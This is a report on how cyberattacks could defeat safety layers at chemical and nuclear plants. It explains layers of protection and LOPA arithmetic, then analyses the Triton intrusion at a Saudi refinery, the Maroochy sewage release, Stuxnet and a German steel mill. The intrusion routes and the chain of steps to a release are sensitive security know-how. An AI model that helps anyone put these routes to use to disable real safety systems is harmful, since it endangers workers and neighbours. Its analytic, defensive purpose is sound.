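# Cyberattacks on Industrial Safety Systems as a Route to Chemical or Radiological Release

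## How do hazardous plants keep their contents from escaping?

Chemical plants, water works and nuclear facilities hold toxic or radioactive material, and computers run much of the equipment that contains it. Someone who breaks into those computers might cause the material to escape without making a weapon or entering the site. Intruders have reached the ordinary controls of water works and, in the 2017 Triton attack, the separate safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. The subject spans process safety engineering and computer security. It has lately become a matter for AI policy too, because AI developers and lawmakers who plan for chemical and nuclear harm have mostly considered weapons, and a hacked plant may not count as one.

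Whether a break-in can cause a release depends on what other safeguards the plant has. Engineers call each safeguard against a given accident a layer of protection. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), an Indian reprint of the 2003 first edition of the international standard IEC 61511-1, defines a layer as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". Independence is an important part of this definition.

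A pressurised steel vessel of toxic liquid, heated by a steam coil, illustrates how the layers work. Heating the liquid produces more vapour, which raises the pressure, and if the pressure rises far enough, the vessel's steel or one of its joints gives way.

### Ordinary control, and the people watching it

In a control loop, a sensor measures the temperature of the liquid, and a controller compares the reading with the set point, the temperature the operators want. The controller then opens or closes the steam valve slightly to bring the temperature closer to the set point. The loop runs continuously, and each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, US National Institute of Standards and Technology).

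In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and operates pumps, valves and motors. Operators use a display that shows the temperature and pressure and lets them change settings, mainly the set point, which is the temperature the PLC aims for. Engineers use a separate engineering workstation to write the PLC's program and load it, so someone at the workstation can change how the PLC behaves. These machines and the networks that connect them make up the plant's industrial control system. Every part of this first layer except the valve and the simplest sensors contains a computer.

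Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), observes in *Control systems* that companies install such controls chiefly for economic reasons. Safety engineers give them little credit for reducing risk. A company may not assume that its ordinary controls fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. IEC 61511 lets designers count ordinary control as a layer of protection, but only if they credit it with cutting risk less than tenfold. HSE is stricter, treating a control failure as the start of the accident and giving the controls no credit as a defence against it. That seems right for the vessel, since a steam valve stuck open would itself overheat the liquid.

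If the temperature keeps climbing, an alarm sounds and an operator should cut off the steam. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system, the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred. A serious upset can also set off so many alarms at once that the operator misses the one that matters.

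The alarm usually reaches the operator through a computer. Dial thermometers and hand-operated valves work without a computer, and Stouffer and colleagues say both can limit the damage when digital readings are missing or corrupt. They are slower, though, and someone may have to travel to the valve.

### The system that shuts the process down

The next layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, its own controller (the "logic solver") and its own valve on the steam line. It shuts off the steam if a reading passes a preset limit, and otherwise leaves the temperature alone. Some designs use three sensors and act when any two agree, so that one broken sensor can neither trigger a needless shutdown nor prevent a necessary one. The logic solver can be a set of simple relays or a complex programmable controller similar to the PLC that runs the process. In most of the cases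 relevant to this report it is programmable, so the layer meant to catch one computer's failures depends on another computer.

Engineers measure the reliability of such a system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed, such as when a vessel overheats. Two linked standards sort these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in every industry, and IEC 61511 applies the scheme to process plants such as refineries, chemical works and paper mills.

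| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that act only on demand, in practice about once a year or less. For functions that must work continuously, the standards set hourly failure rates. A level applies to one complete function, from the sensor to the valve. Manufacturers sell components with a certified level, but HSE points out that plants must still check the whole chain, and that the valve or other device at the far end is often the least reliable part. Level 4 is rare in process plants. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a designer who calculates that it is needed should first consider changing the process or adding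 another layer.

### Failing safe and failing dangerously

A safety instrumented system can fail in two ways. In a safe failure, it shuts off the steam when nothing is wrong, and everybody notices because the plant loses production. In a dangerous failure, it would not shut off the steam if the vessel overheated. This may go unnoticed, because during normal operation a failed safety system looks much like a working one.

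Engineers therefore look for hidden faults with proof tests, in which they trigger the system and check whether the valve moves. The probability of failure on demand depends heavily on how often they test. Suppose the equipment develops a dangerous fault once in 100 years on average, and the plant tests it every year and repairs any faults it finds. On average, a fault will begin halfway between two tests and stay hidden for six months. If λ is the yearly rate of dangerous faults and T is the time between tests in years, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2, or 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, which falls in the band for level 2. To qualify for that level, the system must also meet the standards' requirements for spare hardware channels and for discipline in how engineers write and change the software.

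Designers try to ensure that failures leave equipment in a safe state. On the vessel, compressed air might hold the safety valve on the steam line open against a spring, so that if the air or the electrical signal is lost, the spring closes the valve and the heating stops. This works less well where safety requires the plant to do something, such as pump in emergency cooling water, because a power cut is then dangerous unless the plant has reserve supplies. Fail-safe design also responds only to the loss of a signal or power, which limits its protection against attacks. If a controller stops checking the temperature but keeps sending the "all is well" signal, the valve stays open.

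### Layers without a computer

A relief valve sits above the liquid, and a strong spring holds it shut until the pressure in the vessel is high enough to lift it. Some vessels have a rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts at a chosen pressure, in addition to the valve or in place of it. Neither device contains electronics. For quick studies, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) assigns a relief valve a 0.01 probability of failure on demand, assuming that its design suits the job and the plant inspects and maintains it. Published values range from 0.1 to 0.00001.

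A spring-operated relief valve has no software to reprogram, so it is the most reassuring layer against a cyberattack, but it protects only against excess pressure. It relieves that pressure by letting some of the vessel's contents out, so if the vessel holds a toxic liquid, the outlet has to lead to equipment that can handle the discharge, commonly a flare or a treatment unit.

If the vessel still leaks, the last layers of protection are containment and emergency response, which reduce the harm. A bund, which is a low wall around the vessel, holds spilled liquid, and drains carry it away. Staff evacuate and fight the leak, and the authorities warn the neighbours. Walls and drains have no computers, but gas detectors and public warning systems often do.

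### How plant networks lost their isolation

For a long time, the computers in these layers were hard to reach from outside. Industrial control systems ran on special hardware with their own communication protocols and were isolated from other networks. Safety instrumented systems had no connection even to the ordinary controls, a separation engineers call an air gap.

Plants today usually keep some of that separation by arranging their networks in levels. In the Purdue model, sensors, valves, controllers and operator displays are on the lowest levels, the systems that manage the whole site's operations are above them, and the office network is at the top. Firewalls between the levels block all traffic that the plant has not expressly allowed. A buffer network between the plant and the office, called the "demilitarised zone", lets each side leave data for the other without a direct connection.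 Some plants replace a firewall with a one-way gateway, which lets production figures out but no commands in.

Several ordinary business decisions have weakened the separation. Managers wanted to monitor production from their desks, and engineers and suppliers wanted to diagnose faults remotely. Plants also replaced the special equipment with cheap standard networking and familiar operating systems, which have well-known weaknesses. HSE's *Cyber security* lists the internet, company networks, maintenance work and software upgrades among the possible sources of a threat. Maintenance work and software upgrades can introduce a threat even in a plant with no permanent outside connection.

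Repairs are also slow. Stouffer and colleagues estimate that control equipment lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. A plant that runs around the clock may have to wait for the supplier to test a software fix, then schedule the installation days or weeks ahead. Many of the sensors and valves at the lowest level of the network cannot authenticate themselves, so a controller may be unable to tell a true reading from a forged one.

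The safety instrumented system has changed in the same way. Some suppliers now sell control and safety systems as one integrated product, which makes it easy to pass information from the safety system to operators. The product must still meet IEC 61511. But Stouffer and colleagues warn that combining the two systems could give a sophisticated attacker access to both, and they advise plants to keep them separate enough to match that risk.

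### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis to decide whether the vessel has enough layers. They estimate how often something starts the accident and multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails. AIChE's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Basics* describes the method as a common way to choose the safety integrity level a plant needs.

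Suppose the control loop sticks and overheats the vessel once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, the safety instrumented system has the probability of 0.005 worked out above, and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0000005 per year

That is one ruptured vessel in two million years, a rate too low for anyone to check by waiting. Confidence in the figure therefore depends on the steps used to calculate it. *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle*, a paper on using the method, claims only an order-of-magnitude answer, and only where the plant has followed the rules for what counts as a layer.

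The main rule is that the layers of protection must be independent, because multiplying two failure probabilities gives the chance of both failures only if neither makes the other more likely. Suppose the alarm and the safety system take their readings through pipes that the same sticky deposit can block. Multiplying gives a chance of 0.1 × 0.005, or one in 2,000, that both fail. If the deposit has blocked both pipes one time in a hundred, the true chance is at least twenty times that. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and IEC 61511 requires designers to look for it between the layers, and between the layers and the ordinary controls. Designers reduce the risk by physically separating the layers and using different kinds of equipment for them.

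The multiplication also assumes that failures happen by chance. Nobody can predict when a particular piece of hardware will wear out, but failure rates can be estimated from experience and multiplied together. The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes these random failures from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in design, software or operation and which, according to the text, cannot be given a statistical rate. An intrusion is much closer to a systematic failure. The intruder chooses when to act and may reach the control loop, the alarm and the safety system through one network, which is the common cause that the designers tried to rule out. Spare equipment may not help, because whatever defeats one controller may also defeat an identical one.

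Safety engineers know about the problem. HSE (2017) noted in a talk that the second edition of IEC 61511 contains specific requirements on cyber threats. But a requirement doesn't provide a number to use in the multiplication. Stouffer and colleagues estimate the likelihood of accidents from historical evidence. For attacks, they consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, none of which is a failure rate.

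## What did the 2017 Triton attack do, and how close did it come to a release?

The Triton attack of 2017 is the first publicly known case of intruders tampering with a safety instrumented system. They broke into a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia and put malware on the controllers designed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The plant stopped twice as a result, in June and in August. Published accounts report no physical damage or release.

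The security firm FireEye called the malware Triton, Dragos called it Trisis, and the US Department of Homeland Security called it HatMan. The first two names come from Triconex, the Schneider Electric safety controllers that the intruders attacked. The plant's owner has said little in public, so most of what is known comes from US prosecutors, security firms, journalists, Schneider and an investigator named Julian Gutmanis. These sources disagree on several points.

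### The plant and the way in

US prosecutors did not name the refinery. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), funded by the US Department of Energy, identifies it as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. The fullest account, which E&E News published in 2019 using non-public documents and many anonymous sources, also names Petro Rabigh. But *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), from the US research organisation MITRE, says that no third party had confidently identified the victim. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and Sumitomo Chemical of Japan launched Petro Rabigh as a joint venture. The complex covers 3,000 acres and makes more than five million tons of petrochemicals a year.

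It is unclear when the intruders first got in. Prosecutors date their entry to the office network to May 2017, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Gary Williams of Schneider told a user conference that the intrusion might have begun about two years before the August attack, according to Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* (2018). Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, put it at 2014 in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). Part of the difficulty may be that others had also broken in. Gutmanis found unrelated malware that had been at the plant for years, which makes it harder to tell who left the oldest traces.

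Accounts agree more about the intruders' route. The plant's network was designed to be secure, with a buffer zone between the office computers and the industrial control system, but Gutmanis said that someone had configured the firewall there badly and that the intruders got through it. They used stolen credentials and a server that stores process records to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. From there they could study how engineers communicated with the controllers and prepare to do the same.

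One physical obstacle remained, a key switch on each controller that determines whether it accepts a new program. Engineers turn the key to "program" to change the shutdown logic and should otherwise leave it in "run", which blocks such changes. Staff had left some of the plant's controllers in "program", and E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only those. According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), the "run" position would have made manipulation much less likely.

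Schneider and the consultancy ARC Advisory Group concluded that human error had enabled the attack, according to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*. This conclusion suits Schneider as the manufacturer, but the evidence from the key switches and the firewall supports it. Both safeguards needed only someone to check that they were set correctly, not new technology.

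### A shutdown that looked like a fault

The first shutdown happened in early June. Idaho National Laboratory dates it to 2 June, a Friday, but Gutmanis says it happened on a Saturday evening. Prosecutors allege that the intruders had installed an early version of Triton on a controller linked to the plant's sulphur recovery and burner management. Within minutes, the safety system shut down the refinery, which stayed offline for about a week.

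Nobody at the plant suspected an attack. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports Gutmanis's view that the inquiry was too narrow because it covered the failed unit's mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity. He blamed Schneider, which he said attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure and returned the unit to service.

Schneider disputes this. It told Dark Reading that the plant had removed the controller's main processors and shipped them to a Schneider laboratory in California. Cutting the power had cleared their memory, so no trace of malware remained. The laboratory could check only whether the parts worked, and they did. Schneider also said it had nobody on site at the time, but E&E News reports that Schneider specialists ran tests there. The public record does not show which account is correct.

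If Schneider's version is correct, it was odd that the controller stopped the refinery, because the controller had no fault and nothing was wrong at the refinery. But such a shutdown looks like an ordinary safe failure, and safety engineers usually check the equipment for the cause.

The mistake gave the intruders two more months. Gutmanis said they ran their programs several times between June and July. They also collected more passwords, according to the indictment, and built a new version of Triton.

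### The August shutdown and the discovery

The safety system tripped again at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017. (Dark Reading's 2019 article gives the date as 7 August.) The new version of the malware had copied itself from one controller to others within hours, and investigators later found six infected controllers. Control-room engineers on the weekend shift saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant.

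Each Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on what to do. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller treats it as faulty and takes it out of service. In August, program code failed a validation check between the processors, and the controllers went into a "failed safe state" (FireEye, quoted in CircleID, 2017), which shuts the process down.

The comparison between processors is meant to catch hardware faults, such as a corrupted bit of memory. Here it caught an intruder whose changes had disrupted the code. Schneider says its product worked as designed, while Gutmanis says the plant "got lucky", and both descriptions seem fair. The check worked, but it caught a programming mistake, and the intruders had already spent two months trying to correct their mistakes from June.

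This time the plant looked beyond the controllers. Engineers noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which should have been isolated from each other. Saudi Aramco sent a team that included Gutmanis, and they found the files later called Triton on an engineering workstation. Gutmanis told CyberScoop that the intruders had been inside so long that they had grown careless and left their tools behind. At first the team could not rule out an employee as the culprit. They also worried that whoever was responsible had planted something destructive to go off once the intrusion was discovered.

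The intruders deleted traces of Triton from the workstations in mid-August. When the plant changed its passwords and began sending login codes to employees' phones, the intruders arranged to receive some of the codes. Prosecutors allege that they returned some weeks later and broke into a file server to learn how the refinery had responded to the shutdown. FireEye, which the plant had hired, took over removing them.

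Idaho National Laboratory reports that the August stoppage lasted about ten days and cost an estimated $938,000 in revenue. That figure is hard to believe if the whole facility shut down, as the laboratory also reports, because E&E News puts the company's sales at more than $9 billion a year, or over $1 million an hour. Either most of the site kept running, as E&E News suggests by reporting that "part of" the complex went offline, or the estimate leaves out most of the loss.

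### What the malware was for

Triton let its users remotely read a safety controller's program, write a new one and check what state the controller was in. The effect on the plant would depend on the shutdown logic they used it to install. The new logic might, for example, raise the temperature at which the system cuts off the heat, or remove the cut-off altogether.

Public information is most limited on this point. Dragos did not receive the separate files that held the replacement logic, and it wrote in December 2017 that the malware's implications for safety were unknown. In its 2022 announcement of the charges, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the US Department of Justice alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety systems from functioning while everything appeared normal. The announcement does not give the technical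 evidence for this.

Even working logic of this kind would not have been enough. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security, in a report that SecurityWeek quotes, thought the malware could do great damage if an attacker also disrupted the process, but would do nothing catastrophic by itself.

### Who was behind it

Iran was the first suspect because it had a motive and investigators found signs that a hacking group linked to its government had probed the plant's networks. But FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) later stated with high confidence that a Russian government laboratory in Moscow, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (CNIIHM or TsNIIKhM), had supported the intrusion.

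FireEye's case rested on several kinds of evidence:

- A single user had tested versions of some of the intruders' tools in a malware testing environment, at times just before they appeared in a victim's network.
- One tested file contained a nickname belonging to a person in Moscow, whom an old social media profile described as a professor at the institute.
- An internet address registered to the institute had taken part in the intrusion, and somebody had also used it to follow news coverage of Triton.
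- The intruders' working hours matched the Moscow time zone, and some of their files contained Cyrillic text.

Time zones and Cyrillic text are weak evidence, since a careful intruder could fake both. The internet address and the testing records are stronger evidence. FireEye thought it highly unlikely that employees had acted without the institute's approval, because they would have had to do risky work from its network for years unnoticed. FireEye also withheld some of its evidence, so outsiders cannot assess all of it.

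FireEye had no specific evidence that the institute did or did not build Triton itself, and inferred only that the institute probably had the expertise. Jeffries and colleagues, however, report that FireEye had high confidence that the institute developed the malware.

On 23 October 2020, the US Department of the Treasury (2020) sanctioned the institute for knowingly undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. Chemistry World reported that the Treasury held the institute responsible for building customised tools that enabled the attack. Britain also sanctioned the institute and said it was responsible for the attack.

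In June 2021, a US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, on charges of conspiracy to damage an energy facility, an attempt to do so, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The first two charges each carry up to 20 years in prison and the third up to five. The Justice Department unsealed the charges in March 2022. The FBI's wanted notice, in a copy on ccinfo.nl, dates the alleged conspiracy from August 2014 to July 2018, which fits Lee's view that the group had been active since 2014.

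On the day the charges were unsealed, the State Department offered $10 million for information leading to the arrest of a defendant or the identification of other conspirators. The Justice Department's announcement, last updated in February 2025, mentions no arrest. The charges are allegations, and Gladkikh is presumed innocent.

### What the group did next

Prosecutors allege that after the attack was discovered, between February and July 2018, the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. The Treasury also accused the group of probing US energy infrastructure for weaknesses in 2019, according to CEP Magazine (2021).

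In April 2019, FireEye disclosed that the group had broken into a second critical infrastructure facility using a new set of tools (CERT-EU, 2019). The group had allegedly been in the facility's networks for almost a year before it reached an engineering workstation for the safety system. Neither FireEye nor CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, identified the site.

FireEye's researchers suspected that there were more victims, noting in Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active researchers warn* that some of the group's tools had gone undetected for years and that the group took care to hide. Schneider offered to check its customers' Triconex controllers for the malware, and Andrew Kling, a Schneider executive, said in ITPro Today's *Schneider Exec on Why Triton Malware Still Matters* that the checks had found no other infected site. But the checks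 covered only Schneider's equipment and only the customers who accepted the offer, and they would miss a group that had reached the workstation but not yet the controllers.

In March 2022, the FBI warned that Triton remained a threat and that the group behind it was still targeting energy companies worldwide, according to Packet Storm's *Feds Allege Destructive Russian Hackers Targeted US Oil Refineries*. At the same time, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Department of Energy issued a joint advisory, *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, which assessed more broadly that Russian state hackers continued to threaten US energy networks.

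### What did the intruders want?

The simplest explanation is that the intruders wanted to stop production, since that is what happened. Dragos gave this some support in December 2017, when it judged a shutdown to be the most likely result of tampering with a safety system. Physical damage would require detailed knowledge of the process, which an intruder probably could not get from the network alone. But this argument is about what is easy to do, so it is weak evidence of what these intruders were trying to do.

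The attackers' conduct suggests that they wanted more than a shutdown. FireEye inferred this from their repeated failed attempts to deliver working logic to the controllers, according to TechTarget's *Triton framework used in industrial control attacks*. They had already caused a shutdown in June without being noticed, and if that had been their goal, they could have stopped there or repeated it. Instead they spent two months on a better version of the attack. The August shutdown then exposed them, which was a poor result if they hoped to stay hidden.

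US prosecutors and the British government believe the intruders meant to cause physical damage. The British sanctions entry, reproduced in Firmas.lv's *Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics*, cites evidence that the shutdown was inadvertent and states that the institute was trying to cause "a highly dangerous physical consequence", possibly an explosion. In 2018, Lee called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people", according to SecurityWeek.

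The choice of target is the best evidence for this view. A safety controller holds little that a spy would want, and Jeffries and colleagues note that the attack offered no financial gain. Anyone who worked for months to rewrite shutdown logic probably wanted to stop it from working when needed.

It is still unclear when the intruders meant to use it. People who spoke to E&E News thought that they planned to keep their access and wait for the right moment. CERT-EU likewise suggested that such groups may be preparing for contingencies. US intelligence officials have described Russian hackers elsewhere gaining access to power and fuel networks that they could exploit in a crisis. A plan to wait would also explain why the intruders chose a Saudi target even though relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017.

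Gutmanis also raised the possibility that the plant was a "testing ground" for attacks on other targets. The group's later interest in US refineries is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with the plant being one of many targets rather than a test.

It seems most likely that the attackers wanted an option to use later. This would explain the long stay, the secrecy and the repeated attempts to make the malware work, without assuming that anyone in Moscow ordered an explosion at a friendly country's refinery. It also overlaps with the damage theory, because such an option is useful only if it can do damage. No published evidence shows whether anyone had decided to use it. In October 2018, Williams of Schneider, whose company had examined the malware closely, said, "We still don't know the intent of this attack."

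### How far it was from a release

Investigators found malware on six safety controllers and traced the August shutdown to a failed comparison of program code. They did not find a process running out of control. Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. According to Fortune (2022), US officials told reporters that the refinery's work with sulphur could lead to an explosion if not properly regulated. These are reasonable inferences from what a plant of this type contains, but they do not establish what the intruders had set in motion.

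The controllers shut the plant down because their own code was wrong, and no published account mentions a dangerous temperature or pressure that evening. Press accounts do not always make this clear. E&E News opens its article by describing the safety systems as acting in a "last-gasp effort to prevent a gas release and deadly explosion", though the same article reports that the engineers on duty saw nothing out of the ordinary.

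The intruders had entered the office network, crossed into the plant's network, reached the engineering workstation and put code on the controllers. To cause a release, they still had to keep that code in place without tripping the plant, install logic that would ignore a real emergency, and push the process beyond its safe limits. The remaining layers of protection would also have had to fail.

The intruders failed twice at the first of these steps. The second is possible in principle, since Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have confirmed the malware's capability in test environments, but nobody has shown that the intruders had logic that would have worked at this plant. They may have been closer to the third than the shutdowns suggest, because investigators took the breach of the safety system as a sign that they had breached the ordinary controls too. With access to both,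 they could have disturbed the process and disabled its protection together, though no published account reports that they tried. On the last step, Dragos expected a plant's other safeguards to limit the damage in most cases.

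## What else must go wrong before a disabled safety system leads to a release?

A plant can run normally for years with a safety instrumented system that no longer works. For a release to occur, the process must also become dangerous, the other layers of protection must fail, and a vessel or pipe must leak or rupture. *Consider the consequences* (Wyman, 2017) describes the physical effects of a cyberattack as a cascade. The attack first corrupts or blocks the control system, which disrupts the equipment and then the process. This damages pipes and tanks, and finally harms workers and neighbours.

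### The chain from intrusion to release

At a plant like the one with the heated vessel, an attack harms people only if all of the following happen:

1. An intruder gains access to the computers that run the process and, where the safety system is separate, to that as well.
2. The intruder understands the process well enough to know which changes would be dangerous.
3. The process leaves its safe limits.
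4. The safety instrumented system does not shut the process down.
5. The mechanical layers, such as the relief valve, fail or do not protect against this kind of accident.
6. The vessel or its pipework lets the contents out.
7. The material reaches people before they can get away.

Access alone achieves little. Wyman draws on a model by Michael Assante and Robert Lee that divides an attack on industrial controls into two stages. Intruders first break in and gather information, much as they would in any office. They then develop and test an attack for that particular plant, which takes time and engineering knowledge. Wyman therefore advises plants to guard their piping diagrams and operating manuals as closely as their network diagrams.

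Disabling the safety system does not itself make the process dangerous, so SANS, a US organisation that trains security staff, classed Triton as a "supporting attack". It suspected that Triton's makers had or were planning a companion tool to attack the plant's ordinary controls. Published accounts of Triton describe no such tool. Without one, an intruder would have to wait for the process to go wrong by itself.

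The vessel itself can withstand some excess pressure. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, complain that analysts often assume a catastrophic leak once the pressure passes the relief valve's setting. (Bridges and Dowell helped to devise layer of protection analysis, or LOPA.) Manufacturers test vessels at 130 or 150 per cent of that setting, depending on the design code. Seals and instruments may begin to leak at about the test pressure, but the three engineers do not expect the vessel to rupture until the pressure reaches several times its rated maximum. An attack could therefore get past the relief valve and still cause only a small leak.

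### A worked example

Suppose that a fault outside the control system, such as a surge in the steam supply, upsets the vessel once in ten years. Engineers call this the initiating event. The ordinary controls usually correct it but fail to do so one time in ten. AIChE allows them this credit only when they did not cause the upset themselves. The safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred, and so does the relief valve:

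0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

That is one release in a million years. Now suppose an intruder deliberately causes the upset and has defeated both the ordinary controls and the safety system.

| | Random failure | Attack that defeats both computer layers |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | 0.1 per year | 1 (the intruder causes it) |
| Ordinary controls fail | 0.1 | 1 |
| Safety instrumented system fails | 0.01 | 1 |
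| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Release | 0.000001 per year | 0.01 per attempt |

The two computer layers had cut the risk a thousandfold, and the attack removes all of that protection at once. *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* (O'Brien, 2023) warns of this kind of common-cause failure.

The one-in-a-hundred figure applies only once an intruder has succeeded at everything difficult, including the step at which the Triton intruders failed twice, so it is not the chance that an attack on such a plant causes a release. It also can't be converted into a yearly rate, because nobody knows how often capable people try.

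The relief valve's 0.01 probability of failure also has a different meaning here. It reflects the chance that a valve has stuck or corroded since its last inspection. A valve that works during one attempt will probably work during the next, so a hundred attempts on one vessel are not a hundred independent chances of failure. The figure also doesn't apply to accidents that don't involve excess pressure. Where layers are not independent, Bridges and colleagues recommend fault trees or event trees, which can represent shared causes. But these methods need probabilities too, and nobody has reliable ones for attacks.

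Even for random failures, the numbers are rough. According to Process Improvement Institute's *Estimates of accident frequency per scenario and per site*, a factor of 0.01 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.001, depending mostly on how well the plant controls human error. Bridges and colleagues add that the usual calculation for a safety instrumented system covers only its instruments, and leaves out the chance that staff have bypassed the system or miscalibrated several sensors in the same way. A system calculated to reach level 3 may therefore perform at level 1.

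The example shows why an intruder would gain little by disabling the safety system and waiting. The vessel suffers an upset once in ten years and the controls fail to correct one in ten, so it needs its safety system about once a century. A plant that tests the system every year would have many chances to notice the tampering before then. A large site has many such vessels, so an accident somewhere would come sooner, but only if the intruder had disabled the protection on all of them.

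### A sewage release in Queensland

Several attacks have had physical effects, and the best documented one caused a release. In early 2000, Vitek Boden sent false radio commands to sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, a rural district of Queensland, Australia. He had been site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the control system, and the local council had rejected his job application. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that he drove around the area issuing commands on at least 46 occasions. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel and killed marine life.

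Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the main overflow to 26 March, ten days after engineers had confirmed that a person was causing the faults. The central computer could not control the system, so the council had sent workers to operate the pumps by hand, but they could not keep up. Stouffer and colleagues recommend manual operation as a fallback when digital controls fail, but it was not enough at Maroochy, which had 142 pumping stations. The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars on repairs, clean-up, monitoring and security, and the contractor reportedly spent more than 500,000. Faults did not return to their normal level until October, six months after Boden's arrest.

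Witnesses at Boden's trial said that the intruder probably knew the system better than the council's own technical staff did. Boden also faced fewer obstacles than an intruder at a chemical plant would. Abrams and Weiss found that the system had no cybersecurity defences. He did not have to burst a vessel or get past a relief valve, because sewage keeps arriving when the pumps stop, and a station overflows if they stay off long enough.

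The record is strong because prosecutors had to prove their case in court. According to Queensland Judgments, Boden was found guilty on 30 counts, including one of causing serious environmental harm, and received a two-year sentence. In May 2002 the Court of Appeal set aside six convictions but left the sentence in place. Abrams and Weiss wrongly report that the court rejected his appeal that March. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2003.

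### Damage without a known release

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, required even more knowledge of its target. Its makers designed it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed the code and found two separate attacks. The earlier and more complex one interfered with a protection system, years before Triton. That system mainly kept production going when individual centrifuges failed, unlike a safety system that shuts a plant down in an emergency. Langner concluded from the code's precision that its makers knew in detail how the plant and its equipment worked.

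Stuxnet's physical effect is less certain than many accounts suggest. Wyman states that it destroyed up to 1,000 centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) is the source of that number. It used international inspectors' reports to show that Iran replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Albright and his colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, but they could not rule out poor manufacturing or confirm that the plant used the type of equipment the malware looked for. Iran's president admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic energy organisation said the malware had done no harm. Three years later, Langner still considered the outcome unclear.

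Neither analysis describes a release. Langner argues that the attackers took great care to avoid catastrophic damage, because such damage would have exposed them. They seem to have wanted the centrifuges to wear out early. In that case, the attack stopped short of a release partly because the attackers chose to limit the damage, and attackers with other aims may not do the same.

Langner and Wyman draw different lessons from this. Wyman emphasises the planning and process knowledge that such attacks need. Langner thinks it naive to take comfort in that, because the general tactics would work elsewhere and an imitator would not need a state's resources. But his own analysis gives a reason to think copying would be hard. Iran changed the plant's layout over time, which would have made the earlier attack useless. An imitator could reuse the general approach but would still have to learn about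 the new plant and keep that knowledge up to date.

BSI (2014), the annual report of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, describes an attack on a German steel mill in less than a page. The report says that intruders used deceptive emails to enter the mill's office network and then worked their way into its production networks. Control components, and then whole installations, began to fail. As a result, the staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage. The agency rated the attackers' skills as very advanced and said they knew the industrial controls and production processes in detail. It did not name the mill, date the attack or say who was responsible.

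Lee, Assante and Conway (2014), in *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, rated a government agency's account of the attack "probably true", four on a scale of zero to five, because the agency had a good record but nobody else had confirmed the account. They believed the attackers meant to cause the damage, but the agency's text does not say so, and the intruders could have caused the failures unintentionally by interfering with systems they only partly understood. Lee and colleagues saw no indication that anyone was hurt, and they credited the mill's physical safety engineering for this. That is plausible, but the agency gives no details of the safety systems that would confirm it.

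The mill also shows that plants cannot always rely on shutdown for safety. A fault in the Saudi refinery's controllers stopped the process safely, but a blast furnace needs working controls to stop safely, so losing them can itself cause damage.

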